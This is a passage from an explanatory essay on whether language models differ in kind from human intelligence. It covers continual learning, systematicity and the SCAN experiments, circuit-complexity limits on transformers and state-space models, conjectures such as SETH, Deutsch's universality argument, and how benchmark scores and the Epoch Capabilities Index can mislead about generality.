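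Doing this continuously is hard in practice. Developers have to turn the messy record of an agent's work into useful training examples and update the model without damaging its other abilities. Frequent updates are expensive, particularly if every user has a different version. Shapira suggested a harness that watches the agent, takes notes and starts another training run every few days. Lampinen thinks that a combination of notes, retrieval and distillation may be enough, and that cost has often limited this approach more than any basic inadequacy. He also thinks something more fundamental might have to change. Language models have a sharp boundary between what is in the context and what is in the weights, whereas brains learn on overlapping timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime.

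Byrnes agrees that a model which kept training on its own discoveries would be a continual learner. He predicts that a closed group of language models trying this would get worse instead of better, but that claim is separate from his argument about fixed weights, and more speculative. If such a loop did work, the developers would have added a new learning algorithm, perhaps without changing the transformer at its centre. This particular difference in kind, if there is one, therefore need not be a difference in architecture.

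### Observations that would count against each side

A laboratory could run a smaller version of the textbook experiment. Researchers would write a book on an unfamiliar subject in layers, with each concept defined by the ones below it, and keep it out of the model's initial training data. One copy of the model would get the book in its prompt, and another would train on the book and a large set of exercises. Both would then answer questions that depend on two, five or twenty layers of new concepts.

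If the copy with only the prompt kept up at every depth, Byrnes would be wrong about context windows. If it fell behind at about the same depth however large the model and however long the context, increasing either would not be closing the gap, and those who expect scale to be enough would have to explain why. Or each larger model might get a few layers deeper before it fails. That would look like a difference in degree, although each extra layer might still require so many resources that reaching twenty would be impractical.

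Experiments on whole agents would test the sealed box more directly. Researchers could leave agents with fixed weights and plenty of storage in an unfamiliar simulated world for several months, with no access to human writing about it. If the agents kept improving long after the early gains, with later discoveries relying on earlier ones, that would count heavily against a difference in kind. A model that updated its own weights and kept improving in a subject without a mechanical judge would also count heavily against it. If agents levelled off while people in the same world kept improving, and larger models levelled off at the same point, that would count against a difference in degree.

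A new discovery by a language model would not settle the question by itself. Lampinen notes that language models have already produced new insights without continual learning, and Byrnes never denied that they could combine existing knowledge into something new. A single failure would not settle much either, since developers may remove it in the next model by buying the relevant data. Chollet's side would find it hard to maintain that skill and learning differ in kind if each generation of models needed less and less practice to master unfamiliar tasks, and the only change was more training on familiar ones. In that case, the additional training data would be producing the ability to learn.

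## Can an architecture make some abilities impossible?

Some authors argue that an architecture can make an ability impossible, however much compute or data a system gets. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that an early type of neural network, whose units each examined only a small part of an image, could not tell whether a shape was in one piece, however it was trained. In the 1980s, critics of neural networks made a broader argument based on how human thoughts fit together. Computer scientists have since proved theorems about what transformers and competing architectures can compute, which are more precise than the 1980s argument but much narrower in scope.

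### Systematicity

Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this systematicity in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). The ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think others made from the same parts. They contrasted knowing a language with memorising a phrase book, where someone can learn any one entry without the rest.

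They explained this by proposing that the mind has a "classical" architecture, which stores symbols made of parts and applies rules to their structure. A rule for "X loves Y" works for any X and Y. In many neural networks of the time, the unit for "John loves the girl" shared no parts with the unit for "the girl loves John", so a designer could build a network with one unit but not the other.

A designer could also build a network that had both abilities. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted this but thought it didn't answer their argument. Human minds are reliably systematic, so a theory of their architecture has to explain why unsystematic minds don't occur. A network that passes a test of systematicity shows only that its architecture permits systematicity. If the network passes because it has come to apply rules to structured symbols, they would say it is a classical system implemented on a network.

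The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa objected that a classical architecture does not guarantee systematicity either. Its rules might allow "John" only as a subject and "the girl" only as an object, so it could produce "John loves the girl" but not "The girl loves John." Supporters of the classical view have to add an assumption about which rules the mind contains, much as supporters of networks have to add one about the weights. This seriously weakens the argument against networks. The argument also never showed that a network could not be systematic, since an architecture can allow an ability without guaranteeing it.

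### The SCAN test

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni studied the question experimentally in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Their dataset, SCAN, pairs 20,910 simple commands with the actions that carry them out, such as "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, including LSTMs, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest.

| Commands kept out of training | Accuracy of the best network |
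|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Those that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Every combination that includes "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Every combination that includes "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last test, the networks trained many times on "jump" by itself and also learned "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", but they still could not carry out "jump twice". They did much better with "turn left" because they had already produced its action as part of longer sequences, for commands such as "walk left".

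Five years later, Lake and Baroni reported in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) that a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters could learn to generalise in this way when they changed how it was trained. Each of 100,000 training episodes used a different invented language, with a few worked examples followed by new instructions. "Dax" might stand for a red circle in one episode and something else in the next, so memorising its meaning didn't help. The network had to learn to work out word meanings from the examples and combine them.

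Lake and Baroni gave a similar task to 25 people, who had to learn from 14 examples. Of the people's answers, 80.7% followed the rules exactly, compared with 82.4% of the network's. On the "jump" test from SCAN, a network trained in this way got less than 1% of commands wrong, while the same transformer with ordinary training did far worse.

That comparison kept the architecture fixed, so it is good evidence that the training had caused most of the failure. The network still failed on commands that required longer sequences than it had been trained on. Fodor and Pylyshyn could also correctly point out that one transformer became systematic and an identical one did not, so the architecture does not guarantee systematicity. Still, it would have been wrong to conclude from the 2018 scores that neural networks can't combine familiar words in new ways.

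### Five objects and a fixed number of layers

Experiments can only show that particular networks failed. To show that every possible network of some type must fail, theorists study how the work a problem requires grows with the length of the input. They describe a computation as a circuit of simple gates. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps that must be done one after another.

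| Class | What solves the problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Circuits whose depth stays the same however long the input is. A gate can read any number of bits and check whether most of them are 1 | Multiplying two long numbers |
| NC1 | Circuits whose gates read two bits each, and whose depth grows by a fixed amount each time the input doubles in length | Working out whether a deeply nested logical formula is true |
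| P | Ordinary programs whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length | Simulating a given circuit of any depth |

In TC0 and NC1, the number of gates can also grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Every problem in TC0 is in NC1, and every problem in NC1 is in P.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in TC0, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Attention consists of multiplying, adding and dividing numbers, and a circuit of fixed depth can do each of these when the numbers are short. A transformer with 40 layers repeats these operations 40 times regardless of the text's length, and a longer text only gives each layer more to compute in parallel. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*,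 therefore treat a single pass as a shallow circuit that gets wider as the input grows but no deeper.

Keeping track of repeated shuffles of five objects seems to need more depth than that. Take a row of objects, ABCDE, and two moves based on the permutations in *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026):

- X swaps the first two objects and also swaps the third and fourth.
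- Y moves the object in place 1 to place 3, the one in place 3 to place 5, and the one in place 5 to place 1.

The input is a string of moves such as XYYXY, and the task is to give the final row. The order of the moves matters, since X then Y gives EABCD, while Y then X gives BEDAC.

If order didn't matter, the model could count the Xs and Ys, which takes very little depth. With three or four objects, order matters, but a fixed number of rounds of counting still solves the problem. That method first fails with five objects.

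A circuit in NC1 can solve the problem by replacing each pair of neighbouring moves with a single move that has the same effect, then repeating this until one move is left. A string of 1,024 moves takes ten rounds, and doubling its length adds one more. The task is also as hard as anything in NC1, because David Barrington showed in the 1980s how to rewrite any NC1 computation as a string of shuffles of five objects. If a fixed number of layers were enough for strings of every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class, which few theorists believe.

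### Writing the steps down

A model that can write before it answers can easily get around this limit by writing out the row after each move, in order, to the end of the string. Each new row depends only on the previous row and the next move, so a few layers are enough for each step. Every token the model writes gives the computation another pass through the whole network.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that how much this adds depends on the number of written steps. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can simulate any machine with a fixed number of internal states, including one that tracks the five objects. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

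He and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave as this theory predicts. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy any shallow circuit can reach on it. For long strings of shuffles the ceiling is no better than guessing, which is right one time in 60 because the shuffles they used can reach only 60 of the 120 possible rows. They trained small transformers, most with four layers, on strings of 8 to 128 shuffles:

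- Networks that wrote out every intermediate row were right at every length.
- When the researchers erased the finished chain and asked for the answer, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Further training with any of three reinforcement-learning methods did not prevent this.
- Networks trained to answer at once managed short strings and failed on long ones. Extra layers put off the failure but did not remove it.
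- Networks trained to write fewer steps than there were shuffles did not solve the task.

The researchers also proved that filler tokens, or a restatement of the question, cannot replace the content of the chain on a task like this, however the model is trained. Any method of producing an equally useful chain in a fixed number of passes would itself be a shallow circuit, so it would have the same limit.

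They then erased the chains of thought of open models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of a chain did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain did. These results are harder to interpret, because nobody knows the ceiling for such problems. Some of the loss may have occurred because the erased text contained the answer.

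The TC0 theorem therefore limits only what a transformer can do in a single pass. A model that cannot track the shuffles in a single pass may be able to track them with a chain of thought, without any change to its weights, so anyone who claims that transformers cannot do something needs to specify how much the model may write before it answers.

### Recurrent networks that run in parallel

A recurrent network updates a stored state with each token, so it seems well suited to tracking shuffles. An LSTM is, because the way it updates its state can depend on the state in a complicated way. But many of the newer designs that developers consider as replacements for attention are state-space models, such as Mamba, and the common ones use a much simpler update. Each number *h* in the state changes as follows:

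hₜ = aₜ × hₜ₋₁ + bₜ

Here aₜ and bₜ depend on the current token but not on the state. Writing out three steps shows what this simplicity allows:

h₃ = a₃a₂a₁h₀ + a₃a₂b₁ + a₃b₂ + b₃

A computer can calculate all these products at the same time and add them up, without first computing h₁ and h₂. This makes the model fast to train, and it also keeps the model within TC0, as Merrill, Jackson Petty and Sabharwal proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024). In their experiments, an older type of recurrent network learned to track shuffles with one layer, while the state-space models and transformers needed more layers for longer strings.

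The restriction comes from the type of update, not from recurrence itself. If a layer multiplies its whole state by a matrix for each token, different parts of the state can mix, and the order of the multiplications affects the result. Some newer recurrent layers update their state this way and can track the five objects.

Recurrent networks also have a limit that can be proved without relying on any unproved assumption. A state of *b* bits has only 2ᵇ possible values, so a network that reads a text once cannot then reproduce every possible text of more than *b* bits. A transformer can look back at the text itself, which helps explain the interest in hybrids of the two, such as Olmo Hybrid. A larger state would let a recurrent network reproduce longer texts, so for texts of any given length the difference is one of degree.

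### What the theorems leave open

Nobody seems to have proved that TC0 and NC1 are different. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results from an unreleased OpenAI model as of October 7, contains 40 groups of papers on theoretical computer science, none with a title about separating the two classes. Lance Fortnow explains why such proofs are hard in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post about whether P equals NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. To prove that P and NP differ, a mathematician would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible set of weights for a neural network. He adds that researchers have "no real idea of why neural nets have the power they do".

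In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proof concerns circuits that can only add and multiply. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow calls it the most important result in his field so far that year, but says it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes, whose circuits may be much more powerful.

How much of the limit on transformers has been proved depends on how precisely the network stores its numbers. The TC0 result allows the precision to increase slowly as the input gets longer. If the precision is fixed, transformers that answer at once fall into a smaller class called AC0, and mathematicians proved decades ago that AC0 circuits cannot even determine whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. In that setting, tracking the shuffles is provably impossible for long enough strings.

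"Long enough" is the more important qualification in practice. The theorems concern a single network whose inputs can grow without limit. Combining moves in pairs takes only 20 rounds for a string of about a million moves. If each round took two layers, the 40 layers of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash would be enough for a string that filled its million-token context window. So a network that deep could have weights that solve every case that fits in its context window, even though no fixed network can solve cases of every length.

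The theorems do not address whether training would find those weights. The theorem about chain of thought has the same gap, since it establishes that suitable weights exist for any problem in P, but a model trained on human text may have nothing like them. Lake and Baroni's two experiments show how much training can matter. Their transformer could represent a systematic solution all along but learned it only with the right training.

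These limits are also weaker evidence about general intelligence because people have similar ones. Nobody can name the final order of five cups after being shown a hundred shuffles all at once. People follow the cups one move at a time or write the positions down, much as a model does with a chain of thought.

### Faster alternatives to attention

Other theorems concern speed. Attention takes about *n*²/2 comparisons for a text of *n* tokens, and developers would like a method that needs fewer. Theorists call an algorithm truly subquadratic if its running time grows no faster than n^(2−ε), such as n^1.9, for some fixed ε above zero.

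Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, argued that any subquadratic replacement for the transformer must lose some abilities. Their main example is finding the most similar pair in a large collection of documents. They proved that a transformer can do this and that, if either of two conjectures is true, no truly subquadratic method can. The conclusion applies to every such method, including state-space models and designs not yet invented.

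One of the conjectures is about the orthogonal vectors problem. The problem is to decide whether a set of *n* rows of 0s and 1s contains two rows that never have a 1 in the same position, such as 1010 and 0101. If each row records which of a set of topics a document mentions, this means deciding whether any two documents have no topic in common. The obvious method checks every pair. As *The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture* (2017) states it, the conjecture is that no truly subquadratic algorithm solves the problem once the row length is a sufficiently large multiple of log *n*.

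The other is the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). It concerns formulas made of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem of finding true-or-false values for the variables that satisfy every clause. Trying all the values of *v* variables takes about 2ᵛ steps. SETH says that as the clauses get longer, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a vanishing fraction of the exponent. SETH implies the orthogonal vectors conjecture, by an argument that runs roughly like this:

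1. Split the variables into two halves. Each half has N = 2^(v/2) possible settings.
2. For each setting, write a row with one entry per clause. The entry is 0 if the setting already satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't.
3. A setting of the first half and a setting of the second together satisfy the formula if no clause has a 1 in both rows.
4. An algorithm that found such a pair in N^1.9 steps would therefore solve the formula in 2^(0.95v) steps, which SETH rules out.

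In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted SETH, along with the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that even formulas with three variables per clause take exponential time to solve. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in the new running time for clauses of any fixed length is at most proportional to *v* × log log *v* ÷ √(log *v*), which eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of *v*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation of ETH, found by an internal Claude model.

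Alman and Yu's theorems can no longer rest on SETH, but they can still rest on the orthogonal vectors conjecture. The argument above turns a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors into a fast one for formulas, and nobody knows how to do the reverse. As Fortnow says of ETH and SETH in general, disproving them does not disprove what they implied.

But the conjecture has lost much of its support. *More Consequences of Falsifying SETH and the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture* (Abboud, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) had shown that the conjecture also follows from another one, about finding groups of connected points with particular total weights in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Williams, 2026) refuted the zero-weight version of that second conjecture the same October. It also refuted two other standard conjectures, including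 one about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Williams does not report a faster algorithm for orthogonal vectors.

Abboud and colleagues did find other reasons to doubt that a fast algorithm exists. Such an algorithm would also speed up the search for inputs that satisfy circuits much more complicated than these formulas, which the October results don't do. The remaining reason for doubt is that nobody has found one. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a note written two years earlier, which gave this reason for believing the 3SUM conjecture and said that it was not mathematical evidence. Since the October results, years of failed attempts by human researchers are a weaker reason for doubt.

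The refutations and the theorems have little bearing on inputs of practical size. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that any computer could store. Williams's algorithm for 3SUM takes about n^1.9992 steps instead of n², which saves less than 2% for a billion numbers, even ignoring overhead. A similar refutation of the orthogonal vectors conjecture would remove the basis of Alman and Yu's theorems without providing a useful replacement for attention.

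An agent with tools can also avoid this limit easily. A million documents form about 500 billion pairs. A fast model that could not compare all the pairs in one reading could write a short program to do the quadratic amount of work.

### Deutsch and universality

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that whether a computer is generally intelligent depends on its program rather than its hardware. In "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for *Aeon*, he argues from the universality of computation that artificial general intelligence must be possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object, including a brain, to any desired accuracy. But he argues that no improvement to existing programs would produce it, just as making skyscrapers taller would not make them fly.

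Deutsch thinks existing programs lack the ability to create new explanations. A programmer can specify a temperature converter by listing the right output for each input, but can't specify a program that produces a new theory of dark matter this way, because a theory already on the list would not be new. He therefore thinks that general intelligence cannot be defined purely by behaviour, and that progress depends on a philosophical account of how people create knowledge.

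In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch uses the term "jump to universality" for a small change in rules that turns a limited system into an unlimited one. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, but ten digits and a rule about their positions can express any whole number. Deutsch believes that human thought made a similar jump, after which people could in principle explain anything that has an explanation.

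The usual reply is that even very simple systems can be computationally universal. Rule 110, a row of black and white cells updated by eight simple rules, can carry out any computation if the row is long enough. So can a home computer from the 1980s with enough added storage. Dale Schuurmans showed in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023) that an existing language model, with its weights unchanged and an external memory attached, could simulate a universal computer. If universality were enough for general intelligence, all of these systems would be generally intelligent. Universality also cannot be what separates a person from a language model, because both can follow any program step by step, given enough paper or other external storage.

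Deutsch does not argue directly from universal computation to general intelligence, which is the argument this reply defeats. He agrees that ordinary computers are universal but says they lack the right program. His claim is about a universal ability to explain, for which he offers no mathematical definition like the one Turing gave for computation. Without such a definition, nobody can prove that a transformer has or lacks the ability.

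His evidence that a single idea might be enough comes from biology. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ very little, so whatever allows people to create explanations must fit into that small difference. But a human brain also has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, and a small genetic change could make a brain grow larger without giving it a new way to think. The comparison is therefore consistent with either a new kind of program or a larger brain running the same kind.

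## How can benchmark scores mislead about generality?

Most judgements of whether a model is general rest on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Getting from a benchmark score to a claim about general ability takes several steps:

1. The model answered 90% of these questions correctly.
2. It would answer about 90% of new questions of the same type.
3. It has the skill that the benchmark's makers wanted to measure, such as mathematical reasoning.
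4. It could use that skill in ordinary work, where nobody has set out the question neatly.
5. It has a broad ability that would also help with unrelated tasks.

Evaluators observe a model's benchmark score but have to infer its ability. A student who saw the exam paper in advance may do badly on new questions. One who has learned the examiner's habits may do well on new questions too, but without having the skill being tested. Language models can get misleading scores in both of these ways, and in some that students can't.

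### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1950s, when they wanted to test things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They use the term "construct validity" for the extent to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures. Evidence for it can come from the tasks, which should cover every important part of the property, or from how well scores predict behaviour outside the test. Scores should also agree with those from other tests of the same property (convergent validity) and agree less with those from tests of different properties (discriminant validity).

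*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Just over half gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

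BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, shows how validity can fail in a benchmark that developers still use. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies publish when they release a model. One question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

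Desai and colleagues collected the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If BBQ accuracy measured bias, its ranking should have resembled those from other tests of bias. It more closely resembled those from reasoning tests, with an average correlation 0.15 higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A better BBQ score may therefore mean that a model has become better at reasoning without becoming less prejudiced. But tests of bias agree poorly with one another, perhaps because bias is not a single property.

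The same comparison casts doubt on claims about breadth. Rankings on reasoning tests agreed with rankings on knowledge tests about as well as with rankings on other reasoning tests, so a model that leads on both may have one advantage counted twice. In a comparison of tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, whether two tests used the same format predicted their agreement about twice as strongly as whether they were supposed to measure the same thing.

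### Test items in the training data

Developers train models on much of the public web, which includes many benchmark questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. For years, developers used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as evidence of reasoning. Bean and colleagues judge it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but think contamination has probably raised scores over time.

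Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They wrote about 1,200 new problems that matched GSM8K in style and difficulty, kept them private, and tested the same models on both sets. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that assigned a high probability to the text of the original questions, a sign that they had seen them before, tended to lose more. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing.

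A model whose score drops by 8 points on new problems may still solve most of them, so this sort of contamination can exaggerate a skill the model does have. Bean and colleagues also describe a subtler form that involves no copying. Researchers keep the training methods that raise scores on a popular benchmark and discard the others, so over the years the surviving methods come to suit that benchmark in particular.

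### Shortcuts

A model may also do well on questions it has never seen by relying on a pattern that holds only in that test. In the classic demonstration, BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was tested on arguments. Given a claim and a reason, it had to choose which of two statements connected them. It scored 77%, three points below the average for untrained people.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that many of the answers could be guessed from the wording. When only one of the two answer choices contained the word "not", that choice was correct 61% of the time. They added a mirror image of every question, with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that each verbal clue pointed to the wrong answer as often as to the right one. With these questions added, BERT did no better than guessing.

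Newer and more capable systems can also rely on narrow patterns. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could predict the positions of planets almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. This should have been easy if the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation, but the forces it predicted followed a strange formula that changed with the sample of solar systems. The model had apparently learned rules of thumb that worked well enough for orbits but were of little use for other questions about the same planets.

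Even an exam written in good faith can have this kind of bias. AIME, an American mathematics competition that many developers use as a benchmark, doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a good AIME score therefore does not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

### Training for the test

A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still train the model on thousands of similar ones. The model gains real skill at that kind of question, but this is poor evidence of ability at anything else. Chollet's remark that developers can "buy" skill with data applies most directly to this case.

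Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this distorts comparisons between models, using more than 50 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Models released after late 2023 outscored older ones trained with the same compute by several points on MMLU and by well over ten on GSM8K. After the researchers gave every model the same extra training on relevant tasks, the newer models' advantage essentially disappeared. Much of the apparent improvement in model design over several years therefore came from practice at answering this type of question.

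These were base models, before most post-training, and the result does not show that all recent progress is of this kind. But it suggests that two models' scores are hard to compare without knowing how much each was trained for the test, which developers rarely publish.

### Tasks that are easy to mark

Benchmark makers prefer tasks that a program can grade. Reinforcement learning also works best on these tasks, so the abilities that are easiest to test are often the easiest to train. Benchmark scores may therefore rise faster than the ability to do work that only a person can judge.

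Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI models on their own organisation's work. Six models attempted 11 tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The researchers marked the work by the standards they apply to colleagues. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reports that neither of these newer models met Epoch's standard for an employee, although they had the two highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

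Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small sample, and a draft that meets two thirds of the requirements can still save a lot of time. A larger comparison uses paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark appeared, and Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newer models also had better harnesses, which may explain part of the gain. Progress on work that is hard to mark is therefore fast, but from a much lower starting level than the usual benchmarks suggest.

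### Potemkin understanding

Many benchmarks are exams written for people. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue that a short exam works for people only because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake. A language model might make mistakes that no person would, and the exam has no questions to catch them.

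They put the argument formally:

- An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f*\*.
- F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have.
- A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that anyone whose interpretation is in F_h, and who answers all of them correctly, must have the interpretation *f*\*.
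- A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers a whole keystone correctly but its interpretation is not *f*\*. The name refers to Potemkin villages, which were said to be only façades.

To measure how common this is, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at each of two tasks, producing an example and editing one. When they had to recognise examples, about 27% of their answers were wrong. The researchers report this as a "potemkin rate" of 0.55, on a scale where guessing counts as 1. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that they did not rhyme.

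A second experiment needed no human markers. A model that had answered a question correctly wrote related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers in separate conversations. Claude 3.5, for example, wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but disagreed with that answer when it later graded it. Across all the models, the potemkin rate was 0.62, which means that they disagreed with their own answers in about 31% of cases.

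The study's weakest part is its comparison with people. Plenty of students can define a sonnet and still write a bad one, but the researchers did not give the tasks to a human control group. Instead, they argue from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes. They also tried a stricter keystone that required several correct uses of a concept as well as a definition, but the models' later answers were only slightly more reliable. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are not a guide to current systems.

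Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that human exams are valid for language models only if the models misunderstand things as people do. This condition is stricter than their own definitions require. An exam would still work for a model with very strange misconceptions if each one led to a wrong answer on at least one question. A test-maker could therefore study how models fail and write keystones specifically for models.

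### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One response to the weaknesses of single benchmarks is to combine many of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, into one number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method from a technique that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as follows:

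expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model with C equal to D should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point.

Models that took different benchmarks can be compared if the benchmarks have some models in common. Suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 73% on the old one, which puts it 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty, and 27% on the new one, which puts it 10 points below, so the new benchmark is 20 points harder. If model B has taken only the new one and scores 50%, it is 10 points more capable than A and should score about 88% on the old one. A computer does this for all the models and benchmarks together. In the original study, Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 of the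 6,802 possible scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

The scale itself is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It gives an example of two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4, with different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

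The same ten-point gain in capability can look modest on one benchmark and dramatic on another. A sudden jump in a single score may therefore occur because the benchmark's questions are similar in difficulty, an effect the index helps correct for.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026. A single number can hide differences between models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167). The choice of benchmarks also affects the score. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight without changing the questions. Epoch AI adds that developers can inflate their scores by training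 for particular benchmarks, and that makers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, seem to do this more aggressively.

### One ability or shared effort

The index fits well, which it would not if models that were good at one thing were often bad at others. Other methods also find that scores tend to rise together. For Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The first sum accounted for about half of the variation and gave its main benchmarks positive weights of similar size. The second rose with scores on agent tasks and fell with scores on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, so Burnham named it "Claudiness".

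The first component is not necessarily a machine version of general intelligence. Burnham gives two possible explanations for it, and the scores would look much the same under either. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many different tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated and developers have to work on each one separately, but they improve them all at once because customers want all of them.

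Shared effort can produce a common factor, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose coding and mathematics are unrelated abilities, but every developer improves both each year. Across models from many years, this progress contributes a standard deviation of 3 points to the scores on both tests, and everything else adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 1 point to each. The correlation between the tests is 3² ÷ (3² + 1²), or 0.9. Among models from a single year, progress might contribute a standard deviation of only half a point, and the correlation would fall to 0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 1²), or 0.2.

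Real benchmark data have this problem. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks whose models span a wide range of release dates. One benchmark includes models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. The ECI also has a correlation of 0.95 with an index built from different benchmarks for *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). This is good evidence that the ECI does not depend much on Epoch's choice of benchmarks, but both worlds would produce this correlation.

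The number of underlying abilities is also uncertain. *ADELE technical blog* notes that one 2023 study of language models found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another found a single general factor.

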